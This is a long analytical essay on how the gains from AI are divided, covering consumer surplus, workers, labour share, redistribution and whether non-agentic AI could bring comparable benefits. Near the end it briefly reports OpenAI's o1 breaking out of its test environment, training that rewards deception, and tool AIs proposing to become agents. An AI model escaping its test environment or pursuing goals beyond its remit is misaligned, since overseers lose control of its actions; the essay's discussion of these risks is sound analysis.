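Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer estimate of $183 billion for July 2026.

These gains are large, but a minority of users receive most of them. In March 2026, half of all users valued the tools at less than $11.48 a month. Together they account for at most $8 billion of the $172 billion, or under 5%. Another 12% of respondents would not give up the tools for a month even for $500. If each of them is counted at exactly $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean, or about half of the measured surplus.

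The total therefore depends heavily on the people whose valuations the survey measures worst. Some of them might have refused $1,000, which would make the estimate too low. Others might have accepted much less if the offer had involved real money, and the researchers acknowledge that hypothetical questions can distort answers. The survey also can't separate benefits to society from advantages over other people. A freelancer who needs AI only because her competitors use it might refuse a large payment to give it up, even though she would be just as well off if neither she nor they had it.

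Users seem to have gained far more from AI than developers did in 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion in consumer surplus, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Collis concludes that about 93% of the gains went to consumers. This probably overstates the developers' share, because it counts revenue as gain even though OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money. It also leaves out chip suppliers and displaced workers.

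The users' share is less certain now. For their 2026 comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion, which the research firm Gartner had forecast in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. Most of this comes from businesses and some from outside the United States, so we can't compare it directly with Americans' consumer surplus. Still, users' gains no longer exceed developers' revenue by anything like the 14 to 1 of 2024. Business customers presumably also get more from AI than they pay for it, but the survey doesn't measure their gains.

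Investors are also paying for part of what users enjoy. Only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns, although some of that spending is for research on future models. It began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. If it has to charge more or offer less for free, some of the current consumer surplus will become company revenue.

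### What workers gain and lose

Workers can gain from AI by getting more done, or lose because employers and customers need them less. Marciniak (2026) reviews evidence of both in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals did writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more problems an hour with AI. The least experienced agents improved most.

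Neither study shows that the workers earned more. An employer whose staff become 15% more productive can raise their pay, serve more customers, or employ fewer people. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers, who sell directly to customers. They found that after ChatGPT and image generators appeared, work and earnings fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, even for freelancers who were good at their jobs.

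*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that chatbots spread quickly but, in their first years, barely changed earnings or working hours for workers as a whole.

The strongest sign of harm so far concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare employment for workers of different ages within the same companies. They grouped jobs by how many of their tasks AI can do. In their August 2026 update, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% lower than among their peers, though the researchers found no widespread displacement of workers.

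The 19% gap is measured against the comparison group, so it isn't the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group grew from 100 to 110, for example, employment in the exposed group would have fallen from 100 to 89. Much of the gap could come from companies hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing people.

Comparing workers within the same company is a good way to rule out some other explanations. If a company hires less because interest rates have risen, the cut should affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike. Remote work is harder to rule out. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are computer jobs that people can do from home, and managers may prefer experienced staff for these because beginners are hard to train remotely. But the 2025 version of the study found a similar pattern when it left out jobs suited to remote work, so remote work is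 unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Wu, writing in September 2026, found no spike in graduate unemployment, which is compatible with the payroll data. Suppose one young worker in five would normally have a highly exposed job, and 19% of those jobs are missing. That affects about 4% of young workers. If three quarters of them find other work, unemployment among young workers rises by only about one percentage point. Those who found other work may still earn less, as the translator did, but unemployment figures wouldn't show it.

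None of these studies covers AI that could do nearly all of a person's work. If such systems arrive, workers' share of income could fall much further than the present data suggests.

### Richer and poorer countries

People in rich countries use AI more. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the Global South. In Anthropic's data on its own users, published in September 2025, a country with 1% higher income per person used Claude about 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person. Claude use is a rough guide to AI use in general, because Claude is only one product and some countries have no access to it.

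The gap between rich and poor countries could be wider in economic gains from AI than in use. In *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. They expect rich countries to benefit more because those countries have more office work that AI can help with, better infrastructure and easier access to the technology. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could widen inequality between countries. These are forecasts, and the measured differences in use can't confirm them.

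How much people use AI also doesn't show how much they benefit from it. A free chatbot may help someone with no doctor nearby much more than someone who could have called one. Surveys like the American one would probably miss this. Someone on a low income might accept $10 to give up AI for a month because $10 matters a lot to her, even if AI helps her more than it helps a richer person who refuses $100.

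Falling prices and open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone with suitable hardware to run, help poorer users most. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Many open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, whom ChinaTalk places six to seven months behind American ones. If those estimates are roughly right, people who can't pay for the newest systems get something similar within a year. They still need computers, electricity and an internet connection, and Marciniak points out that even free models leave users dependent on advanced chips and large cloud companies.

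### Average gains and the gain from speed

The evidence partly supports premise 3. Users benefit greatly from today's AI, many of them pay nothing, and competition has kept developers from taking most of the value. But consumer surplus measures what people gain from having AI at all, while the case for faster development depends on how much they gain from getting better AI sooner.

In the surveys, the average value per American user rose by $26.50 a month between July 2025 and March 2026. If better models caused the whole increase, eight months of progress was worth roughly $31 billion a year to the 98.8 million people already using AI. That estimate is less than a fifth of the total surplus in March 2026, and may be too high because people also learned to use the tools better. From March to July 2026, the value per user fell slightly even though developers released more capable models. The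 total surplus still grew because more people started using AI, and many of them could have benefited from the older models too.

People who want faster progress can reply that consumers' experience is a poor measure of what newer models are worth. Most consumers use chatbots to find information, get practical advice or write, and older models already do these things well. Businesses use AI for harder work, and their spending on it has grown sharply. Anthropic earned almost four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. This is fairly good evidence that newer models are worth more to businesses, but it doesn't show how much of the gain reaches customers and workers, or how much of the spending comes from companies afraid of falling behind competitors.

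Late access for poorer users doesn't by itself reduce the benefit of faster development, just as with a cure that spreads slowly. The benefit shrinks when some people never get access, or when those who get it first use their advantage to keep others out. Nobody has measured either effect for frontier AI. The spread of chatbots is a poor guide to how a cure for ageing would spread, because serving another chatbot user costs a company very little, while a patient may need a patented drug and a hospital to provide it.

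## Who would gain if machines did most of the work

Most people who use AI today pay nothing for it and earn their living from work it can't yet do on its own. The case for speed relies on later systems that could do nearly all of that work. People would then depend much more on what they own, or on what owners and governments choose to give them. How today's gains are divided is therefore a poor guide to whether premise 3 would hold for such systems.

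The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and companies. Trammell and Patel (2025) write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital's share in developed countries has historically varied between 20% and 40%, though it recently reached 44% in American businesses outside farming.

### Why the labour share could fall

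The elasticity of substitution measures how readily companies replace workers with machines when wages change relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to that cost and companies respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. If they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5.

As machines become more plentiful, each one earns less for its owner. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is above 1, earnings per machine fall slowly enough that owners' total income grows faster than wages, and labour's share of national income falls. If the elasticity is below 1, earnings per machine fall so fast that the owners' share shrinks and labour's share rises.

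Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and machine owners 40. The number of workers stays the same while the number of machines grows. Economists often model this with a formula in which the elasticity is constant:

Output = 100 × (0.4 × K^r + 0.6)^(1/r)

Here K is the number of machines relative to today, and r is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Machines | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
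|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (people remain a bottleneck) | 10 times as many | 156 | 146 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times as many | 167 | 166 | 99.9% |
| 2 (machines replace people fairly easily) | 10 times as many | 348 | 112 | 32% |
| 2 | 1,000 times as many | 17,554 | 795 | 4.5% |
| Infinite (machines replace people perfectly) | 10 times as many | 460 | 60 | 13% |
| Infinite | 1,000 times as many | 40,060 | 60 | 0.15% |

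If human work remains a bottleneck, workers keep nearly all the income, but even an unlimited number of machines would raise output by only two thirds. Output could grow further if AI also made the human part of the work more productive. But anyone who expects explosive growth is probably assuming that people stop being a bottleneck, and in that case most of the income goes to owners.

Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. With an elasticity of 2 and 1,000 times as many machines, workers receive less than 5% of the income but earn 13 times as much as before. In the main example in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.4%, so the labour share also falls. Wages would fall only if the elasticity were above about 3.

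Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not replaced labour easily in the United States. But nearly all of that evidence comes from machines that needed people to run them. AI that could run the machines itself would change how easily capital replaces labour, so we can't predict it from past estimates.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model what happens when machines can perfectly replace workers. If 100 workers earn $50,000 each and a company adds a machine that does one person's work, there is more labour for the same tools and buildings, which pushes the wage down by, say, $100. The workers lose $10,000 in total, which goes to the owners of the tools and buildings. The machine also earns about $50,000 for its own owner. Society is richer, but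 all of the gain goes to owners.

Over time, investors add more tools and buildings to match the extra labour. In the simplest version of the model, this brings the wage back to where it started, so workers get none of the growth and their share of income falls towards zero. Workers do worse if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Land then limits production, real wages fall, and landowners take the gains.

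Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work but that computing power is always limited, so a worker is worth what it would cost to replace her with computing power. If replacing a nurse would take $80,000 of computing a year, a hospital might pay her up to $80,000. Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI. But they would stop rising with the economy, because nobody would pay the nurse more than the machine costs. Labour's share of income would still approach zero.

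By his own figures, this endpoint doesn't seem close. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a person's at 10^15 to 10^18. Computers would therefore need between 8,000 and 8 million times their present capacity to match eight billion people. If capacity doubled every year, that would take 13 to 23 years. The comparison is very rough, since a computer may need far less computing power than a brain to do a particular job.

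### Who owns the machines

If most income came from capital, who gained would depend largely on who owned that capital. Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to describe how unequal that ownership is in the United States. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% hold 54% of those shares and the poorest half hold 1%. Poorer Americans who have wealth often have it in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an AI-run economy.

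Suppose the poorest half of Americans now receive 15% of national income. If all income came from capital and were divided according to who owns shares today, they would receive 1%. Without redistribution, the economy would have to grow to 15 times its present size before their income returned to today's level.

Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would then keep growing. The rich save more of their income, and they can buy into private companies that small investors can't. In the past, accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, which partly corrected the inequality. Full automation would remove that correction. Almost everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the transition and kept saving, or to their heirs.

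The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, investors have little reason to choose a country for its large population. This complicates Bostrom's point that the poor have more to lose by waiting for AGI. Someone who earns $2,000 in a country growing by 4% a year could expect to earn about $9,600 in 40 years without AGI. If AGI ended this growth, it would have to raise her income almost fivefold in some other way just to match that.

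The economist Brian Albrecht thinks this picture is too extreme. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that the labour share reaches zero only if machines replace people perfectly or capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if investors keep earning enough to make saving worthwhile, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes that harder because it makes machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel themselves cite research finding that chips lose about 30% of their value a year, while an old rule of thumb for capital in general is 5 to 10%. An investor who wants a 5% return on such chips has to earn about 35% a year before counting that loss.

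Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income could rise to 50, 60 or 70% and then stop. That is a good reply to the claim that owners would end up with everything, but it gives less support to premise 3. If the labour share fell from 60% to 30%, output would have to double to keep total wages the same.

Other critics doubt that today's owners would stay in charge. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises a reply by the analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it contradictory to imagine that AI could do everything while property laws stayed the same. He also points out that people found new kinds of valuable work when farming stopped employing most of them. Other readers of the essay fear that AI systems would control the capital, in which case no one, including the heirs of today's rich, would inherit the gains.

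### The optimistic case

Someone whose wage never rises can still gain if AI makes the things she buys cheaper. Medical advice, legal help and teaching could all become much cheaper. If a household spends $40,000 a year and AI cuts the price of half of what it buys by 90%, the same purchases cost $22,000. The main threat to this gain is a rise in the price of scarce goods, such as the land in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. If the household spent the other half of its budget on housing and other scarce goods, and their prices rose by 90%, its total spending would return to $40,000.

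Ownership is also wider than the Gini figures suggest. About 58% of Americans own at least some shares, often through pensions. Someone with $50,000 in shares that pay 4% a year receives $2,000. If AI made those payments 20 times as large, she would receive $40,000 and might not need a wage. Trammell and Patel complain that ordinary savers can't buy into the leading AI companies, which is less true since Anthropic's stock market launch. But the company was already worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so its earlier investors had taken most of the gains up to that point. None of this helps the 42% of Americans who own no shares.

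Taxes could spread the gains beyond the owners of capital. If automation raised average income from $20,000 to $200,000 and all of it went to owners, a 20% tax divided equally would give everyone $40,000, twice the old average. The owners would still have far more than before. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should be easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. Redistribution would still discourage saving, though, which would slow growth in an automated economy.

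Finally, people may still prefer humans for some work, such as caring for children or performing music. As machine-made goods became cheap, customers would have more to spend on human services, and those workers' pay would rise. If customers always spent 20% of their income on these services, the labour share would stay near 20%. In an economy 100 times as large, total wages would be 33 times as high as today.

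This depends on how strong the preference is. Restrepo asks whether parents would really keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked a human touch. Trammell and Patel add that the labour share would collapse if customers treated the machine version as a close substitute, even if machines didn't take over every job. Music supports both sides. People still pay for concerts a century after recordings became cheap, but concerts are a small part of most people's spending.

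### Gains that could be shared and gains that will be

A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. In the earlier example of the translator, AI passed the test because the total gain was $27,000, although she lost $20,000 and nobody compensated her. Anyone who defends faster AI by adding up the extra income it would bring is in effect applying this test. Premise 3 is a stronger claim, because it is true only if the benefits actually reach people.

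Korinek and Stiglitz make this distinction central to their paper. They argue that worker-replacing AI could leave everyone better off under fairly broad conditions, because much of what owners gain is a windfall. In their model, a $10,000 tax on the owners of the tools and buildings would restore what the workers lost without discouraging anyone from building the machine. In practice, tax officials would struggle to separate windfalls from returns on new investment. If redistribution wastes too much, compensation may be impossible, and workers would be right to oppose the technology.

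They also argue that compensating workers through redistribution does roughly what insurance would have done, so it isn't charity. Before anyone knew who would be a worker and who would own an AI company, people would have insured themselves against AI cutting their wages if they could, but nobody could buy such a policy in time.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines which policies would work. In its model, production needs both thinking, which people or AI can do, and physical capital such as chips and robots. As long as some essential tasks still need people, workers keep a substantial share of income in the long run. Once AI can do every essential task, the share going to physical capital approaches 100%. The share going to AI software approaches zero, because software can run on any suitable hardware and soon stops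 being scarce.

| Policy | How it works | Long-run effect under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Gives everyone an equal stake in capital, which they can't sell | Makes ownership and income more equal |
| Capital tax with equal payments to all | Leaves ownership alone and shares part of the returns | Makes income more equal |
| Permits for chips and robots | Charges companies before they build, and shares the revenue | Makes income more equal and is harder to evade |
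| Tax on land, energy or consumption | Shares the revenue equally | Makes income somewhat more equal |
| Tax on AI use, or "token tax" | Shares the revenue equally | Has almost no effect |

Growiec and colleagues accept that a token tax could help in the short run, but their long-run result depends on software becoming cheap. If one developer had the only system good enough for important work, it could keep charging a high price, and a tax on that income would still raise money. Their model gives only the direction of each effect, not its size, and it assumes that people keep control of AI.

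Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers while their labour still matters. Lower returns mean less investment, so each worker has fewer machines to work with and earns less. Both sides could be right about different periods, so the timing of such a tax is important. Growiec and colleagues report research that favours consumption taxes during the transition, because a constant tax on spending doesn't discourage saving.

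Capital can also leave a country that taxes it more. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. If she earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in the other country, it takes most of a decade before she has twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax. If she earns 100% a year, it takes no more than a year. They conclude that countries would have to tax capital together, and admit that this would be very hard to arrange.

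### What companies and governments have promised

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, is the best-known proposal for binding companies in advance. AI developers would sign a legal commitment to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign early, because signing costs little while such profits are unlikely. No leading developer appears to have signed.

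Suppose the clause took half of a company's annual profits above a threshold of 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. Nvidia is far below that threshold, since even its annual revenue is running at less than $400 billion. A company that made $5 trillion in profit would have to give away $1.9 trillion, or nearly $240 for every person alive. That would greatly help the poorest people, but it wouldn't replace most people's wages. The clause would also raise nothing if profits were spread over many companies that each stayed below the threshold.

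OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it began taking outside investment. It limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it restructured and replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

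The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but probably much worse if OpenAI builds the kind of AI that the case for speed is about. Suppose the old limits had allowed investors $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI ended up worth $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old arrangement but gets $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI ended up worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $2.6 trillion plus whatever the extra shares bring under the new one. In both cases, the Foundation decides who benefits from the money, and nobody else has a legal right to a share.

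Public wealth funds give a government, rather than a charity, a stake in the gains. Norway's fund invests the country's oil income abroad and holds roughly $2 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Alaska's fund pays every resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. A fund that held shares in AI companies would also provide some of the insurance that workers couldn't buy, because it would pay out the most if AI replaced them. How much people received would depend heavily on the size of the stake. Anthropic's public benefit fund, at about $75 billion, would come to less than $10 per person if it were divided equally among everyone in the world.

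Norway's and Alaska's funds also pay only their own residents. Some proposals would share money, computing power or access to AI systems across borders, including a global fund for AI that a United Nations advisory body recommended in 2024. The record of similar schemes is mixed. COVAX, which was meant to bring COVID vaccines to poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 and delivered less than half of that. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. The same could happen with a new treatment for ageing if factories could make only a limited amount at first.

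Very fast growth, however, could help the poorest people a lot even if rich countries gave no larger a share of their income. Rich countries now give about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. If their combined income rose from $70 trillion to $700 trillion and they kept giving that share, aid would come to $2.1 trillion a year. Divided among the about 700 million people in the poorest countries, that would be $3,000 each, more than most of them live on now. This assumes that rich countries would keep up their present rate of giving and direct the aid to the poorest countries.

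### When nobody needs workers

All of these arrangements depend on governments or owners continuing to share, and many people doubt that they would. Trammell and Patel describe the objection, which draws on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Industrialisation helped democracy spread because it made owners and states depend on large numbers of workers who could organise and refuse to work. If machines did the work, strikes would no longer threaten owners or states, and if machines also did the fighting, a government would no longer need its people's cooperation to put down a revolt.

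Korinek and Stiglitz also worry that owners of machines that can do everything would have no reason to support public schools. Industrialists had one because they needed skilled workers, and their support eventually helped wages rise. The owners of these machines could also use their growing wealth to oppose redistribution.

Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which AI may spread more widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce. They don't want anyone to hold the world to ransom, but they think people could keep enough power to demand a say in how governments use resources. They compare this to how people started going to gyms when their work stopped giving them exercise. A society could likewise choose to keep power widely shared once work no longer spreads it automatically.

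A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might lose influence to AI, finds this unconvincing. Biological weapons kill people, so they would do less harm to a state the more it ran on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to watch or control anyone who might use them. Governments now depend on people as officials, soldiers and police as well as workers, and AI could replace them in all these roles at about the same time. The comment seems right about threats of violence, and they would be a terrible basis for sharing even if they worked.

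A better reply is that many people already receive income without much economic power. Pensioners can't strike, yet most rich democracies pay them generously, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Some Gulf monarchies offer a harsher comparison. They live largely on oil and spend heavily on their citizens, but give them little political say and share much less with the migrant workers who do most of the labour. Norway has shared its oil wealth under democratic control, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil.

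These cases suggest that established democracies might keep sharing for some time after most of their citizens had stopped working. They are less encouraging about people who can't vote where the owners live, which would include most of the world's poor. The states involved also still needed human officials and soldiers, so these cases can't show what would happen over several generations if states no longer needed them.

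Workers probably have the most power to secure a share of the gains before machines can replace them, which is a reason to give people a stake in capital early instead of promising to tax it later. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby to keep tax-funded payments from growing as fast as capital income, whereas the value of a stake grows automatically. A later government could still confiscate people's stakes, but that would be more visible than letting payments fall behind.

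## Whether specialised or non-agentic AI could bring the same benefits

Premise 4 is that no less risky route yields comparable benefits. One route that might be safer is to restrict the kind of AI that developers build. Specialised AI works in a single domain, such as predicting protein structures. Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals by acting in the world. A system can be specialised and still act, like a self-driving car, or be general and only answer questions, like a chatbot that can't use other software. The systems people fear most are both general and able to act, so whether premise 4 holds depends on how many of the benefits need AI that is both.

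### Three proposals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes getting superhuman abilities from many separate services instead of one all-purpose agent. One of his examples is a translation system, which receives a text, returns a translation, and stops. It may need deep knowledge of history and chemistry to translate well, but money, power or a longer existence would not improve the translation. If developers train it to minimise computation as well as errors, they also remove any processing that doesn't help it translate.

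Drexler would keep the systems that develop new services separate from the services people use. A finished service would stay fixed, so developers could test it thoroughly before release. Independent systems could also check each other. If one designed a bridge, others could look for faults in it, and different tasks and training would make collusion between them difficult. Because one service would develop new ones, the collection could eventually do anything AGI could. Drexler concludes that a single general agent would offer no compelling extra value.

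In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) rejects only AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He argues that this combination makes people effective and would also let software replace them entirely. He would allow AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human but can do nothing else. Systems with two of the three properties would be legal but need much more care.

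Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Developers of more limited systems could avoid this liability, which would give developers a reason to build them. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he adds that people should make the important decisions, and that any autonomous part should come with a calculated failure rate and good reasons to believe it.

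*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that could be very general and very intelligent but would not act. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose someone asks whether a drug will damage the liver. If theories with a combined probability of 70% predict no damage and the rest predict damage, the system should report a 30% risk rather than answer no.

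Developers train many current systems by rewarding behaviour that gets good results, and sometimes deception produces those results. Bengio and colleagues would instead train the Scientist AI only to explain a fixed set of data accurately, so changing the world could not improve its score. Its predictions can still affect events, such as when a forecast that a candidate will win brings her more votes. To avoid this, users could ask the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist.

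Scientists could use such a system for research, including on how to build safer superintelligence. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the harm that another AI's planned action might cause and blocking the action if the risk were too high. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because their training method has a single correct solution and more computing would bring the system closer to it. But the full guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit, and the paper presents a research plan, not a working system.

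### AlphaFold and new antibiotics

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists use these shapes to understand what a protein does and where a drug might attach to it. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, and researchers had found roughly 200,000 in half a century. In 2022, DeepMind released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

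The Innovation Growth Lab reported in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite work connected with it. Some of this difference might be because the most productive laboratories adopt new tools first. More structures also don't automatically lead to more medicines, since many drugs still fail in clinical trials.

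AlphaFold worked on a problem with clear right answers, and it could learn from protein structures that biologists had been publishing in a shared database for decades. Few problems in biology have so much clean data. Nobody has a comparable database on why some people age slowly, for example.

Specialised AI can sometimes work with much less data. In 2020, researchers at MIT tested about 2,300 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a model on the results. They used the model to search about 6,000 other compounds, and it picked out halicin, which other researchers had once studied as a diabetes drug. Halicin killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and cleared infections in mice. In 2023, a similar search led to abaucin, which works against a dangerous hospital bacterium.

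Neither compound has become an approved medicine. Companies also sell very little of a new antibiotic, because doctors keep it in reserve. The American company Achaogen went bankrupt in 2019, less than a year after regulators approved its new antibiotic. A more general AI could find more candidates, but it wouldn't by itself give companies a reason to sell them.

In all these cases, people chose the question, did the experiments and decided what to do with the results. The AI needed neither broad knowledge nor autonomy.

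### What general models have added

General models have had their clearest scientific success in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. According to The Next Web, they include a proof that the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, holds for one class of objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

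*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions these manuscripts along with several other results. One is a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Another is a proposed proof, also in Lean, of a conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

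A successful Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, even if nobody trusts the model that wrote it. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means and whether the result is important, and doing that for hundreds of manuscripts will take time.

These results are good evidence for the value of generality. A system like AlphaFold could not have produced them, and a model that has learned methods from many areas of mathematics can combine them in ways that a specialist might miss. The results are much weaker evidence for the value of autonomy, because a proof is a piece of text, and a model can write one without a bank account or a long-term goal. However, developers usually train models to reason by rewarding successful attempts, which Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. Nobody yet knows whether a Scientist AI would be as good at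 mathematics.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, shows how developers can use a general model within narrow limits. A language model proposes computer programs, a separate program scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. It has found faster ways to multiply grids of numbers and improved the design of computer chips. AlphaEvolve looks much more like one of Drexler's services than an all-purpose agent, but it works only where a computer can score its attempts.

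The evidence from biology is more contested. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that they had studied the system for four years and shared their findings with Claude. No independent investigation appears to have established how much Claude contributed. If Claude mostly built on the group's findings, it sped up the work of scientists who already had a good lead. The case would support premise 4 only if Claude had done something important that scientists with a more limited tool could not have done.

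### Gwern's case that agents outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick with tool AIs, because agents are more useful in the market and more intelligent.

His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person's decisions take up half the time in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. The better the AI becomes, the more there is to gain by removing the person. Human supervision may also make the results worse. In chess competitions where humans and computers played as teams, the human partners once improved the computers' play, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games. And most customers want an AI to do a task for them, such as driving them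 somewhere, rather than advise them on how to do it.

Gwern argues that agency can make an AI more intelligent. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, whereas an agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Experiments that adapt to early results often reach an answer with far less data than those with a fixed plan. He adds that an agent can imitate a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

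He has so far been right about the market, since the leading companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that companies build agents because their users want them. They also argue that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not developers intend this. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a fault in the test.

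Language models have weakened Drexler's forecast in another way. He expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Building one model for many tasks has turned out to be easier than he expected, so developers have less reason to build a separate system for each.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can help choose experiments without being an agent. Given the probability of each theory, it can calculate which experiment would best distinguish between them, and people can then decide whether to run it. That would preserve much of the advantage Gwern describes. Drexler argues that companies and armies have good reason to automate decisions that must be fast, but much less reason to automate strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and people have time to evaluate advice.

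Gwern's economic argument also matters more for some benefits than for others, because an agent could have a decisive advantage in finance but a very small one in medicine. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and scientists spend six months of that reviewing the AI's suggestions. Removing their review would save only 5% of the time, compared with half for the trading system.

Tools might still bring the benefits even if they would lose to agents in an open market, but governments would have to restrict agents, as Aguirre proposes. Bengio and colleagues think countries would agree more easily to such restrictions if a safer system offered many of the same benefits. Gwern's argument therefore casts more doubt on whether people will choose the less risky route than on whether it would work if they did.

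### How tools could lead to dangerous agents

The essay *Tools want to become agents* describes a user asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them, so the best plan might be to turn it into an agent and let it do the work. A careful user could reject this plan, but a hurried or ambitious one might accept it.

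Turning a tool into an agent may not be difficult. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could ask a Scientist AI what to do to reach a goal, act on its answer, report what happened, and ask again. A simple program could automate this loop, and the whole system would then be pursuing a goal even though the AI was still only answering questions.

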